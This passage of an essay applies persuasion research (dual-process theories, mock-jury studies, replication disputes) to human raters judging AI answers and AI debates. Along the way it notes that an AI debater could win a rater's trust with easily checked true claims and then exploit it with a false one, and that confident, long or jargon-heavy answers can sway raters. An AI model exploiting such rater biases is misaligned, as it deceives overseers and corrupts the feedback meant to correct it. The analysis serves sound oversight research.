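In the remaining five studies, researchers told people that others would learn their opinion. Those people were slightly harder to persuade, by 0.17 standard deviations, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Johnson and Eagly suggest that people who expect an audience prefer a moderate position that is easy to defend. They may still read closely to sound well informed. Johnson and Eagly put Chaiken's first experiment in this group because her students expected an interview. That would help explain why it gave weaker results than the exam and razor studies, although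 five studies is a small number.

All three motives can make a judge work hard, but only the wish to be accurate makes her try to find the right answer. A rater who dislikes a conclusion will look for flaws in the answer that reaches it and examine the other less critically. A rater who wants to please her employer will try to work out which answer the employer prefers. In the HSM's terms, both raters can reach the confidence they want without finding out which answer is correct, because they want to be confident about something else.

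A personal stake doesn't reliably make people want to be accurate either. It did in the exam study, but it can also make people prefer a particular conclusion. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, proposes that a stake leads to unbiased reading only when people know little about the topic, and reports two experiments with some support for unbiased reading. The proposal fits Johnson and Eagly's finding that the studies of values mostly used issues on which people were already well informed, while most of the studies of outcomes used issues that were new to them. Specialist raters are therefore more likely to spot an error in pharmacology, but also more likely to have an existing view about the drug, which could bias their verdict.

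A more serious problem with the studies of outcomes is that nearly all of the effect Johnson and Eagly found came from studies by Petty, Cacioppo, their collaborators and a colleague from the same doctoral programme. In this group's studies, having a stake in the outcome increased persuasion by strong arguments by 0.56 standard deviations and reduced persuasion by weak arguments by 0.58. In other researchers' studies, the corresponding figures were 0.14 and 0.01, neither distinguishable from zero.

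Johnson and Eagly checked whether the first group had simply written better strong arguments and worse weak ones. Independent readers' ratings gave no sign of it. The group may have been better at making students feel they had a stake, or may have left its weaker results unpublished, and Johnson and Eagly couldn't tell which. They add that they hadn't set out to test the ELM. For that, the more important comparison would have been how much argument quality matters at each level of involvement. (Later attempts to replicate the theories' main findings come up further on.)

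The figure for weak arguments matters most to oversight, since a judge's main job is to catch the bad answer. It is also the least reliable, because even in the full set of studies, Johnson and Eagly had to drop four of the seventeen results before the rest agreed with one another. They suggest that a stake might have little effect here because a careful reader who meets weak arguments may feel that she hasn't learned enough either way, and so reserve judgment. A rater who has to choose between two answers can't reserve judgment.

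### Whether pay and accountability help

Paid raters rarely have a personal stake in whether an answer is right, so developers have to motivate them some other way. The obvious way is to pay them more for correct verdicts, which gives them a reason to care only about accuracy.

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested how large payments affect four well-known errors of reasoning: ignoring how common something is when interpreting evidence about it, letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it, failing to think through hypothetical cases, and giving the first answer that comes to mind. The participants, 1,236 college students in Nairobi, worked for no incentive, for ordinary laboratory payments, or for payments a hundred times larger, which came to more than a month's income.

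With very high monetary stakes, students took 40% longer to respond, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all. The money did not come close to removing the bias on any task. The largest gains came from relying less on intuition.

These students weren't reading persuasive messages, so the study doesn't test either theory directly. But it is closer to a rater's work than the persuasion experiments are in one way, because the researchers could score performance and not just agreement. The result fits the earlier model of a cue and a check, in which a larger stake makes a judge more willing to check but no better at it. The gains from relying less on intuition are what one would hope to see where people could have found the right answer but hadn't stopped to look.

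Based on the Nairobi results, a bonus scheme could make raters spend considerably more time on each comparison without changing their verdicts much.

Accountability, the expectation of having to justify a verdict to someone, has had similar results in research on videotaped confessions. The camera angle affects how voluntary a confession looks. Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues told some viewers that they would have to justify their assessment to a trial judge (*Accountability and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions*). Those viewers went through the material more carefully than viewers who didn't expect to justify their assessment, but the camera angle still biased them.

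The same laboratory tried four other remedies in *Further Evidence of a Robust Point-of-View Bias in Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter, Beers and colleagues, 2002). The researchers had viewers deliberate, warned them beforehand, directed their attention to what the suspect said, and showed them a longer confession based on a case. None eliminated the bias.

A likely reason is that the camera angle affects how the confession looks to the viewer. Even if she pays closer attention, she still sees it from the same angle, and the suspect's words give her no reason to correct for that. In the razor ad, by contrast, a student who thought about the sports stars could see that they had nothing to do with how well the razor shaved. More effort should help with a cue that judges can recognise as irrelevant, but help much less with one they don't notice. The confident tone of an AI answer could be either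 kind of cue, depending on whether the rater notices the tone or just finds the answer clear.

The verdict also depends on who the judge is accountable to. Johnson and Eagly describe experiments in which people who knew a discussion partner's position moved towards it before the discussion began. When the experimenters cancelled the discussion, opinions went back to roughly where they had been. Similarly, a rater who knows that her supervisor likes thorough answers and will review her work has a reason to prefer the longer answer on the medicines question, even if she suspects it's wrong.

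Checking her verdicts against questions with known answers would avoid this, because she would then please the supervisor by getting the answer right. A developer can mix these questions in with the rest without telling her which they are. But they need to include cases where the longer and more confident answer is wrong, or she can pass every check by following the cue.

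## How time, distraction and difficulty change what decides the verdict

Even if the developer has motivated the rater to get the medicines question right, she may run out of time before she reaches the mistake, fail to understand the sentence that contains it, or understand the sentence but fail to think of what is wrong with it. Petty and Cacioppo class all of these as limits on ability. Each weakens the influence of the arguments in a different way, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

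### Distraction

Early experiments often found that distracted listeners were easier to persuade. One explanation was that distraction stops people from thinking of objections. Another was that distraction makes a message harder to follow, and people then agree with it to justify their effort. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976), in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, tested the two explanations by varying the quality of the arguments. If people agree in order to justify their effort, distraction should increase agreement with any message. If distraction blocks thoughts, it should make weak arguments more persuasive, because they mostly evoke objections, and strong arguments less persuasive, because they mostly evoke favourable thoughts.

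Students listened to a message about tuition fees while noting where an X flashed on a screen. The researchers flashed the X more often to increase distraction. The results favoured the idea that distraction blocks thoughts. In the experiment on a proposed tuition cut, mildly distracted students agreed more when the arguments were strong than when they were weak, but argument strength made no difference among highly distracted students.

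The tuition-cut results show only that the arguments mattered less to distracted students. According to Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, a textbook caption to those results, heavy distraction "switched them to the peripheral route", which would mean they turned to cues instead. To show that distracted listeners trust cues more, the researchers would have had to vary a cue, such as the speaker's expertise, and find that distraction increased its effect. Chaiken cited the distraction experiments as examples of a systematic view of persuasion, since they concern how well people can evaluate arguments.

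The two effects are hard to tell apart when a judge has to pick a winner, because they can produce the same verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater who reads without interruption puts the correct answer three points ahead for its arguments and the wrong answer one point ahead for its confident tone, so the correct answer wins by two points. If interruptions block four-fifths of the thoughts that the arguments would have evoked, the correct answer's lead on arguments falls to 0.6 points, and the wrong answer wins by 0.4. The tone now decides the verdict, even though the rater gives it no more weight than before.

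Rewriting both answers in the same tone would give the right verdict here, but by so little that another small difference could reverse it. Letting her work without interruptions would restore the better answer's full lead.

### Too little time

A deadline can keep the judge from reading the argument at all. Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, varied how long people could look at a description of a new product and whether its inventor was presented as an expert or a novice. People who understood little of the description relied on the inventor's expertise to judge the product, but expertise had no effect on those who understood more. Unlike in the distraction experiment, the researchers here varied a cue, and they found that its influence depended on ability.

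Mackie and Worth, in a 1989 study of mood, combined a time limit with strong and weak arguments. When time was limited, readers in a neutral mood found strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones, but readers whom the experimenters had put in a good mood did not. When the readers in a good mood could take as long as they liked, they read for longer and found the strong arguments more persuasive. The same time limit can therefore be long enough for one reader and too short for another. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, cite the study as showing that time pressure pushes people towards shortcuts, but it showed this only for readers in a good mood.

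The time a rater needs also depends on how long the answers are. At 240 words a minute, a 900-word answer takes nearly four minutes to read once. If the rater has five minutes and the other answer is two sentences long, she has about a minute left to look for mistakes in either. A wrong answer can therefore benefit from its length twice, because length is a cue in its favour and also uses up the time she would need to check it.

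### Too little knowledge

In their second study, Ratneshwar and Chaiken varied how much prior knowledge readers had to help them understand the description. Again, the inventor's expertise mattered only when comprehension was low.

In a pilot study for the same project, however, readers who couldn't understand a message blamed the source and thought less of the message. Trying to persuade people by being hard to follow is therefore risky. The effect may depend on whether readers blame their confusion on a muddled author or a difficult subject, and an impressive credential probably makes them more likely to blame the subject.

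Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, examined knowledge together with length, the style cue that accounts for much of the appeal of the wrong answer about the medicines. They gave 120 students at the University of Wisconsin, Milwaukee two minutes to list their beliefs about preserving the environment and two more to list things they had done about it. One to two weeks later, the students read an interview with a biology graduate student who said he wasn't strongly in favour of preservation and gave three arguments.

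The arguments were strong in some versions and weak in others. One strong argument was that environmental regulation slows economic growth and raises unemployment. A weak one was that nuclear war would leave no future generations to appreciate the environment. Each argument had about 160 words in the long version and about half that in the short one. Both versions gave essentially the same information, so any effect of length was the effect of a cue.

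The table gives the average difference each change made to agreement with the speaker on a 15-point scale. A positive number means the strong arguments, or the long ones, were more persuasive.

| Beliefs and actions the student had listed | Strong arguments instead of weak | Long arguments instead of short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest | −0.8 | 1.5 |
| Middle group | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Most | 1.1 | 0.1 |

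The students who had listed the fewest items found long arguments significantly more persuasive than short ones, and argument quality had no reliable effect on them. The students who had listed the most showed the opposite pattern.

As in Chaiken's first experiment, however, the evidence that the groups really differed is weaker than the averages suggest. The overall test of whether the effect of argument quality depended on knowledge gave p < .07, and the same test for length gave p < .17. Tests for a steady trend across the three groups gave somewhat stronger results, with p < .05 for argument quality and p < .10 for length.

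It's also not certain that knowledge made the difference. Wood and colleagues counted the beliefs students listed but didn't check whether they were true. Students with more to list also tended to care more about the issue (a correlation of 0.51 in a pretest), so motivation may explain part of the pattern. How much students had to say about a different topic, psychological research, didn't predict how far their opinions on the environment moved. That makes a general trait such as talkativeness an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out caring about the environment.

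One result counts against the idea that uninformed people can't see argument quality. Students who had listed the fewest items rated the strong arguments about four points more valid than the weak ones on a 15-point scale, and the gap was almost the same among students who had listed the most. The less informed students noticed the difference, but the strong arguments didn't persuade them more. Wood and colleagues suggest that these students had noticed superficial signs of quality, such as statistics and respectable sources, but weren't confident enough in that impression to rely on it.

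Asking raters which answer has the better evidence before asking which is right would help developers only if the superficial signs of good evidence went with correct answers. A wrong answer about the medicines can also mention statistics and clinical guidelines.

### Jurors and scientific witnesses

Jurors in a technical trial are in much the same position as an AI debate judge. They hear opposing experts on a question they couldn't settle alone and have to return a verdict. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel showed 54 people from the Princeton area an hour-long video of a fictional trial in which a man claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. The only issue was whether the chemicals had caused his illness, and each side called one scientist.

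The researchers varied the credentials and testimony of the plaintiff's scientist. His credentials were either outstanding, with degrees from famous universities and 45 articles on cancer, or more modest, with degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer articles. His testimony was either fairly plain or full of jargon, with "hepatomegaly" in place of "liver disease". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions of the testimony conveyed the same information. The defence's scientist always had outstanding credentials and gave complex testimony.

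Each juror gave a verdict without discussing the case, and then estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the illness.

| Plaintiff's scientist | Jurors finding for the plaintiff | Average estimated probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex testimony, outstanding credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Complex testimony, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain testimony, outstanding credentials | 64% | 53% |
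| Plain testimony, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

The better credentials helped the plaintiff when the testimony was complex but made no significant difference when it was plain, where the plaintiff did slightly worse on average with them. Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors who couldn't follow the science relied on credentials instead.

The verdicts are weaker evidence than the article suggests. The 91% and 64% correspond to about 11 jurors out of 12 and 10 out of 16. Cooper and colleagues report p = .001 for the difference, but Fisher's exact test on those counts gives about .18. The evidence for an interaction between credentials and complexity is stronger. A likelihood-ratio test on the same counts gives a p-value of about .04, although the published figure is below .01. The probability estimates show the interaction more strongly (p < .001). Still, the jurors watched the video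 in 19 small groups, with one version per group, so the study contains less independent information than 54 separate viewings would.

There's also little direct evidence that the jargon stopped jurors from understanding the case. People in a pilot test found the complex testimony harder to understand, but jurors in the main study answered an average of 7.3 out of 10 true-or-false questions correctly, with no difference between the versions. Perhaps they could remember what the witnesses had claimed but not evaluate it, which a true-or-false test wouldn't detect.

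The most worrying result for oversight is that the scientist with outstanding credentials was much more convincing when he was harder to understand, although he presented the same evidence. The theories' account of ability doesn't predict this by itself, since jurors should have found the plain version at least as easy to evaluate. Cooper and colleagues suggest that impressive language and impressive credentials may have reinforced each other, or that jurors were put off when a distinguished scientist didn't sound like one. If either effect carried over to AI answers, training on such verdicts would reward hard-to-follow answers from a system that people regard as expert.

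### Later research on expert witnesses

Later studies of expert witnesses have had mixed results. In *The "Hired Gun" Effect*, Cooper and Neuhaus (2000) found that mock jurors disliked and disbelieved experts who earned high fees and testified often, especially when the testimony was complex. This supports the idea that complexity strengthens source cues, in this case one that counts against the witness. But Joel Cooper also led the earlier study, so the support isn't independent.

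Results for the expert's gender are contradictory. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) report in their review, *The Message or the Messenger*, that one study found women had less influence than men when the evidence was complex, while another found complexity made female experts more influential. They also found no consistent evidence across the few relevant studies that jurors prefer simpler testimony.

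Gittings and colleagues then ran three mock-jury studies of their own with 1,853 people in total. The expert's education had no consistent effect on verdicts, but how satisfying jurors found the expert's explanation did predict them.

In the first study in *The Message or the Messenger*, 464 people read about a murder case in which an expert linked DNA on a car door to the defendant. Jurors considered an expert with a doctorate more expert than one with a bachelor's degree. The odds of a guilty verdict were about 1.4 times as high with the doctorate, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). Each extra point of satisfaction on a seven-point scale was associated with nearly double the odds of a guilty verdict.

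The first study didn't vary how complex the testimony was, so it isn't a failed replication of the PCB experiment. Jurors rated their satisfaction with the explanation 6.0 out of 7 on average, so most of them probably felt they could follow it. Under both theories, credentials should matter less in that situation. Still, the result makes it harder to claim that lay judges generally defer to qualifications on scientific subjects.

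It also doesn't show that the jurors judged the science well. Gittings and colleagues chose to measure satisfaction partly because people can report it even when they can't tell whether an explanation is correct. Some jurors may also have found the explanation satisfying because they already thought the defendant was guilty. Similarly, a wrong AI answer could leave a rater just as satisfied because it is clear.

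### When the subject is beyond the judge

A judge who can't find a flaw may still recognise it when someone else points it out, which is much of the hope behind AI debate. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) tested a similar idea with mock jurors, who heard two opposing experts, one with strong scientific evidence and one with weak. All the jurors heard a cross-examination about the experts' credentials and other peripheral matters, and half also heard one that exposed flaws in the weaker expert's research. Hearing about the flaws made individual jurors more sensitive to the difference in quality, and so more likely to side with the stronger science.

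That is encouraging, but only the weaker expert's research came under this kind of attack. In a debate between AI systems, the debater with the wrong answer will also claim to find flaws, and the judge has to work out which flaws are real. In real trials, too, cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors see flaws in research only some of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Valerie Hans, in an article on jurors and scientific evidence, proposes letting jurors take notes and ask questions, and giving them tutorials. Of these, only tutorials teach jurors directly, although jurors who know what to ask can learn from the answers.

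For oversight, both theories imply that more time or motivation will restore scrutiny only if the judge would then be able to examine the arguments. A rater who was rushed or kept getting interrupted needs more time or a quiet place to work, but neither of these, nor a bonus, will do much for a rater who doesn't know enough pharmacology to assess the arguments.

Extra effort could even increase her reliance on cues. The mock jurors in the PCB case were told to pay close attention, and Cooper and colleagues assumed they wanted to reach a fair verdict. If people like them can't evaluate the science, they may work harder at comparing the witnesses. A conscientious rater might similarly count the guidelines each answer mentions, or reread both answers to decide which author seems to know more.

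This is still a prediction. Ratneshwar and Chaiken varied time and knowledge in separate studies, so their results don't show whether extra time helps people who lack the knowledge. A direct test would give specialists and non-specialists the same extra time and the same bonus for correct verdicts, using pairs in which the longer and more confident answer is wrong. If the prediction is right, the specialists should improve much more than the non-specialists, even if both groups spend the same amount of time on the task.

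## How cues steer a judge who reads carefully

Even if the rater with the medicines question had a pharmacist's training, half an hour and a bonus for a correct answer, cues could still affect her verdict. The HSM describes three ways a cue and scrutiny can combine, and only one removes the cue's influence.

### Additivity, attenuation and bias

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a patient can safely combine two medicines. Debater A argues that it is safe, and debater B argues that it isn't. The judge knows that A is a specialist medical system and B is a general chatbot, so she has a source cue in A's favour.

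If she finds that A's case relies on a dose that contradicts the drug label, she will probably stop caring that A is a specialist and choose B. In the HSM, this is attenuation, because what she learns from the arguments overrides the cue. If A's case holds up, the cue and the arguments agree, and the HSM predicts additivity, meaning that she chooses A with more conviction than if the chatbot had made the same case.

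A cue can bias the judge when she can't tell whether an important step in an argument holds. A might claim that the body clears the first medicine too quickly for it to interfere with the second, and support this with figures that fit either conclusion. Because she expects a specialist to be right, she thinks of reasons why the step might hold and counts it in A's favour. If the chatbot had made the same claim, she might have seen a gap in the argument.

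Additivity doesn't change the verdict when the judge only has to name a winner, since the cue and the arguments already favour the same side. If she gives scores, however, A scores higher than an equally good answer without the credential, and a reward model trained on her scores could learn to reward whatever made A look like a specialist. Bias is worse because it can change who wins, and the judge may sincerely believe that she decided on the arguments.

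### The answering-machine experiment

Chaiken and Maheswaran tested all three possibilities in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994). Participants read a favourable description of an invented telephone answering machine, the XT-100. For some, the description came from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine known for independent product tests, and for others from a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. The description contained strong arguments, weak arguments or a mixture that left the machine's quality unclear.

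The researchers also varied how important the task seemed. As Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe it, some participants learned that they belonged to a small group whose opinions would carry a lot of weight, and that the machine would be sold in their area. The others learned that they belonged to a large group in which individual opinions didn't matter, and that the machine would be sold elsewhere.

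| Importance | Description | What determined opinions of the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Any | The source alone |
| High | Clear arguments that contradicted the source cue | The arguments alone (attenuation) |
| High | Clear arguments that agreed with the source cue | The arguments and the source, independently (additivity) |
| High | Mixed arguments | The arguments and the source, with the source also affecting how people thought about the machine (bias) |

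A contradiction here means strong arguments from Kmart or weak ones from *Consumer Reports*. The first row matches the low-motivation experiments described earlier. The other three rows concern motivated readers, and the source influenced them in two of the three.

The evidence for bias comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. After giving their opinions, participants listed their thoughts about the description. When the task was important and the arguments were mixed, people who thought the text came from *Consumer Reports* had more favourable thoughts about the machine. These thoughts accounted for part of the source's effect on their opinions, and the rest was direct. When the task was unimportant, the whole effect was direct, as it would be if people had simply trusted the magazine and distrusted the pamphlet.

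Participants gave their opinions before their thoughts, so some may have been justifying a view they had already taken from the source. If so, we would expect the source to have affected the low-importance group's thoughts too, unless those participants weren't motivated to justify their views. The low-importance result therefore makes bias more plausible than justification after the fact, but doesn't rule out the latter.

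### When the cue is other people's opinion

Maheswaran and Chaiken had already found evidence for additivity and attenuation in 1991, in the study where people learned what others thought before reading a message. When those opinions agreed with the message, both heuristic and systematic processing contributed to how much people changed their own opinions.

Even unmotivated readers examined the message when it clashed with a cue, so a misleading cue is partly self-correcting if the text visibly contradicts it. When the text's mistakes aren't obvious, the judge doesn't notice a clash and so has no such prompt to look closer.

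The poll experiment gave people no arguments. Darke, Chaiken and colleagues (1998), in *Accuracy Motivation, Consensus Information, and the Law of Large Numbers*, found that students with a stake in the exam plan took the poll's size into account, but the poll still influenced what they thought about the exams. When the poll showed that most students supported the exams, they thought of points in favour, and these thoughts moved their opinions. Among students with no stake, the poll moved opinions directly.

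So motivation made the students better at judging how reliable the cue was, but the cue still influenced their reasoning. A judge can sensibly trust a source and still read its arguments too generously.

How much a consensus is worth depends on whether its sources are independent, as well as on the size of the poll. In four experiments, *The Illusion of Consensus* found that people were equally confident in conclusions drawn from a true consensus, whose sources were independent, and a false one, whose sources were not. A judge who sees five AI systems agree may overlook that all five learned from much the same text.

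### When letting the cue in is reasonable

Some of this influence is legitimate. Hahn, Harris and Corner take a Bayesian approach to argument, in which an argument's strength depends on both its content and the reliability of its source. *Consumer Reports* has less reason than Kmart to exaggerate, so a reader can reasonably give it the benefit of the doubt on an unclear claim.

The judge's mistake is to count the cue twice. In the earlier model, a cue with a validity of 0.70 gives her 0.70 confidence in the side it favours. If she then reads a step that is equally likely to appear in a right or a wrong answer, her confidence should stay at 0.70. But if the cue makes the step look like good support, and she treats the step as an independent check that is right 60% of the time, her confidence rises to 0.78. After four such steps it is about 0.92, although the steps gave her no new evidence.

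If she wanted to be 90% sure, the HSM's stopping rule would now let her stop. A longer argument with more unclear steps could therefore make her more confident than a shorter one, even if she gave no weight to length itself. She would also think she had judged the case carefully, because she had gone through it step by step.

### One variable, several roles in the ELM

The ELM also allows a cue to affect careful readers, but describes the effect differently. In this model, a source's expertise can play several roles, depending largely on how much the judge is already inclined to think.

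When a judge is thinking very little, she uses expertise as a simple cue and picks the specialist. When she is thinking hard, she may treat expertise as an argument if it bears on the merits of the claim. Suppose A supports its case by reporting that it has reviewed thousands of patients who took both medicines. A careful judge should then consider whether A really has that experience, because it is part of the evidence. Expertise can also bias her thinking, much as in the HSM.

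If she could easily think either a little or a lot, a source's expertise may affect how much she thinks. As in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a credential could make her read more closely or stop her from reading. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) discuss how people seem to scrutinise a message less when its source takes an unexpected position, even though surprise usually makes people pay more attention. This may be because a source arguing against its own interests looks honest. If the maker of one of the medicines had built A, and A argued that the combination was dangerous, the judge might accept this too readily.

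The remaining role of a cue is to affect how confident people are in their own thoughts, which psychologists call self-validation. According to *Source Credibility and Persuasion*, people trust their thoughts about a message more when its source is credible, and rely on them more in forming opinions. This can work against the source. If the judge has found several problems in A's case, learning that A is a specialist may make her surer that she has understood the case and that the problems are real. Researchers have found situations in which a less credible source persuades more.

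*Source Credibility and Persuasion* also proposes that the effect depends on whether the message agrees with what people already believe. People who agree have reason to want their thoughts confirmed, while people who disagree may want to defend their opinion.

These roles call for different precautions when designing a judging task. If the judge learns who wrote an answer only after she has read it, the information can't bias her first reading or change how closely she reads. It can still serve as a simple cue or affect her confidence in what she thought. Withholding it prevents all of these effects, but also deprives her of the information when it is real evidence.

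The ELM allows expertise so many roles that it can explain almost any effect of expertise after the fact, and critics have objected that this makes it hard to refute. It is more useful for prediction when researchers specify beforehand how much a judge will think, because that limits which roles are likely.

### How arguments change the judge's view of the source

The arguments also affect how people see the source. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin (2004), in *The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion*, point out a neglected detail in the exam experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981). The students rated how qualified the author was, "regardless of how you felt about what the author had to say", but the quality of the arguments affected these ratings much more strongly than the description of the author did (F = 39.20 against 4.86).

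On the standard reading of that experiment, students with a stake in the exam relied on the arguments and ignored the source. Reimer and his co-authors suggest that some of those students may instead have inferred from the good arguments that their source was an expert, and then trusted the source. They would still have used the rule that experts are usually right, but with a better way of identifying an expert.

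*On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* (Reimer, Mata and colleagues, 2005) reports a test of this idea. A hundred psychology students in Basel read an article proposing to cut the compulsory credits in one part of their own degree. The article described its author as an advanced psychology student or a younger chemistry student, or gave no information about him. Readers rated the author's expertise on a scale from −4 to +4. They rated the chemistry student at 0.16 when his arguments were strong and the psychology student at −0.91 when his were weak. They rated the author they knew nothing about at 1.50 for strong arguments and −0.63 for weak ones.

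As in the exam experiment, the description of the author had no reliable effect on what these readers thought of the proposal. But their impression of his expertise accounted for about 30% of argument quality's effect on their opinions. In a second study, with 97 students, the share was about 10%, and the evidence for it was weak. Reimer and colleagues report p < .05 for the indirect effect, but only a one-sided test gives that result. The two-sided p-value is about .08.

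Both estimates are also correlational. A student who liked the proposal for other reasons may have credited its author with expertise, so the influence could run from opinion to perceived expertise. Reimer and colleagues acknowledge that other causal explanations could fit their data.

People who don't consider themselves experts may rely more on this inferred expertise. In a study of a website recommending a vaccination for travellers to India, perceived expertise explained part of the arguments' effect only among such people. The second Basel study found a similar pattern when the researchers split students into two groups by self-rated expertise, but the difference wasn't significant when they used the full range of ratings.

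That study also tested what the students knew about the credit rules. Their self-rated expertise was barely related to their scores (r = .13, not significant), though students who rated themselves more expert chose "I don't know" less often. If raters are similar, asking them how well they know a subject would be a poor way to find those who can judge the arguments for themselves.

For AI debate, this research suggests that removing names and credentials won't remove source cues, because the judge can still form a view of each debater's competence from what it writes. That is usually sensible, but a debater could exploit her careful reading by first earning her trust with true claims that are easy to check, then relying on that trust when it makes a false claim that she can't check.

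### Questions beyond the judge

In the answering-machine experiment, a source could bias motivated readers when the arguments were unclear. Oversight is most valuable on questions the judge couldn't settle alone, and many arguments about those questions may look unclear to her even if an expert would find them decisive. This suggests that bias is the usual case in such debates and attenuation the exception. However, this inference extrapolates from experiments on consumer products and student policies, which didn't vary how far a question exceeded the reader's knowledge.

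The closest evidence comes from politics. Chung and Waheed (2016), in *"Biased" Systematic and Heuristic Processing of Politicians' Messages*, argue that arguments about an unfamiliar issue are ambiguous because readers have trouble seeing their strengths and weaknesses. During the 2008 U.S. presidential primaries, they gave 183 students messages about the Cuban embargo and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They attributed the same texts either to each student's preferred candidate or to one from the other party. The candidate's name directly affected the opinions of students with little interest in politics. Among more interested students, it affected their thoughts about the message, which in turn affected their opinions.

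This matches the prediction, but Chung and Waheed tested only two issues, which they expected to be unfamiliar, so the result doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the bias. The students also had a party to defend, so the more interested ones may have wanted their candidate to be right. A rater with no attachment to either AI system might be less biased.

Chung and Waheed also describe a 2003 study by Ziegler and Diehl that did vary the arguments. When the arguments were clearly strong or weak, strong ones persuaded more, whichever politician made them. When they were of middling strength, people had more favourable thoughts about the message and agreed with it more if it came from the politician they preferred. This repeats the basic result of the answering-machine experiment with a different kind of source, though again the ambiguity was in the text rather than in the reader's knowledge.

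A simple model shows what would follow if the inference is right. Suppose a judge always chooses correctly when she finds a debate clear, and the cue determines how she reads it when she finds it unclear. If u is the share of debates she finds unclear and v is the cue's validity in those debates, her accuracy is (1 − u) + uv.

| Share of debates she finds unclear | Accuracy when v is 0.70 | Accuracy when v is 0.50 | Accuracy when v is 0.30 |
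| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 94% | 90% | 86% |
| 40% | 88% | 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 73% | 55% | 37% |

In the middle column, bias does not lower her accuracy, since she would be right just as often if she tossed a coin in the unclear debates. But her mistakes, like those of the persistent checker in the earlier model, favour the side with the cue, so training on her verdicts would still reward using the cue. The last column could apply if debaters with the wrong answer use the cue more because they have less else to offer.

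A biased judge would give the same verdicts if she instead knowingly fell back on the cue whenever the arguments left her undecided. But she could then mark those verdicts as uncertain, and the developer could leave them out. A biased judge thinks she has found reasons for her verdicts, so asking her how sure she is may not identify the doubtful ones.

The inference probably doesn't hold for every question that is too hard for the judge. Bias seems most likely when she can follow an argument well enough to have opinions about it but not well enough to tell whether it is right. Sometimes she will understand so little that she has no opinions for the cue to bias, and she will know that she is relying on the source. Sometimes a false argument will seem perfectly clear to her because she doesn't know the fact that refutes it, and she will accept it with or without a cue.

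A debate also gives the judge an opponent's reading of the same step, which readers of the XT-100 description didn't have. If B can explain in terms she understands why A's figures don't support A's conclusion, the step is no longer unclear, and her own assessment of it can attenuate the cue's effect. If B's objection is as hard to assess as A's claim, the cue may bias her reading of both, so that the specialist seems to be making a subtle point and the chatbot seems to be quibbling.

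One could test this by giving pharmacists and people without medical training the same debates, swapping which debater is labeled the specialist, and asking them to rate each step before they choose a winner. If the inference is right, the label should change the laypeople's ratings of many steps and the pharmacists' ratings of only a few. If it changes the laypeople's verdicts but not their ratings, they are using the label directly rather than letting it bias how they judge the steps.

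## How well the two theories have held up

Both theories predict that argument quality matters more to people who scrutinise a message than to people who don't. The exam and razor experiments strongly supported this, but the same research group ran both.

In 2015, Carpenter combined 134 effects from experiments that compared strong and weak arguments at different levels of scrutiny. According to Simply Psychology's online overview, *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when people scrutinised the message, as predicted. The effect was smaller in studies that measured opinions both before and after the message.

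Simply Psychology calls this the strongest confirmation the ELM has received, because the effects come from many independent laboratories. But the direction of an average doesn't show how well those laboratories agree. When Johnson and Eagly split a related set of studies by research group, nearly all of the effect came from Petty, Cacioppo and their associates. An average can also be too high if researchers don't publish weak results. A large replication is less prone to both problems, because many laboratories follow the same procedure and report whatever they find.

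### The Many Labs 3 dispute

In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris compared people with high and low need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Participants read either strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams. Both groups rated the strong arguments higher, but the difference was much larger among those with high need for cognition.

Many Labs 3, which repeated ten psychology experiments, ran this one with 2,365 people at 20 sites. Strong arguments again received higher ratings than weak ones, but the size of the gap did not detectably depend on need for cognition (p = .72).

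One possible explanation is that the project measured need for cognition with only six questions. This short questionnaire had a reliability of .67, compared with .87 for the full version. The lower reliability would weaken the effect by only about an eighth.

A better defense of the original finding is that readers in Many Labs 3 barely distinguished the strong arguments from the weak ones. The strong arguments scored about 2.4 standard deviations higher than the weak ones in the 1983 study but only about 0.4 higher in the replication, which left less of a difference for careful thinking to enlarge. The replication team checked whether the predicted effect was larger at sites where readers distinguished the arguments better. It tended to be smaller there (r = −.39, p = .087), although 20 sites are too few to be conclusive.

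According to Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Petty and Cacioppo objected to parts of the Many Labs 3 procedure, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu then tested some of those objections. They obtained the original pattern with a revised procedure but not with the Many Labs 3 one.

Ebersole and colleagues then repeated that comparison in nine locations with 1,219 people. The revised procedure again produced the predicted effect, though a much smaller one than Luttrell and his co-authors had found. But they couldn't confirm that it worked better than the Many Labs 3 procedure (p = .135). They still recommend using the revised procedure, with large samples.

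The table compares people one standard deviation above average in need for cognition with people one standard deviation below. Each figure is the approximate amount, in standard deviations, by which the advantage of strong arguments was larger for the first group. The 1983 study instead compared the top and bottom thirds, which are about as far apart.

| Study | Participants | Extra advantage of strong arguments | 95% interval |
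| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) | About 114 | 1.8 | 1.0 to 2.6 |
| Many Labs 3 | 2,365 | Less than 0.1 | Up to 0.2 |
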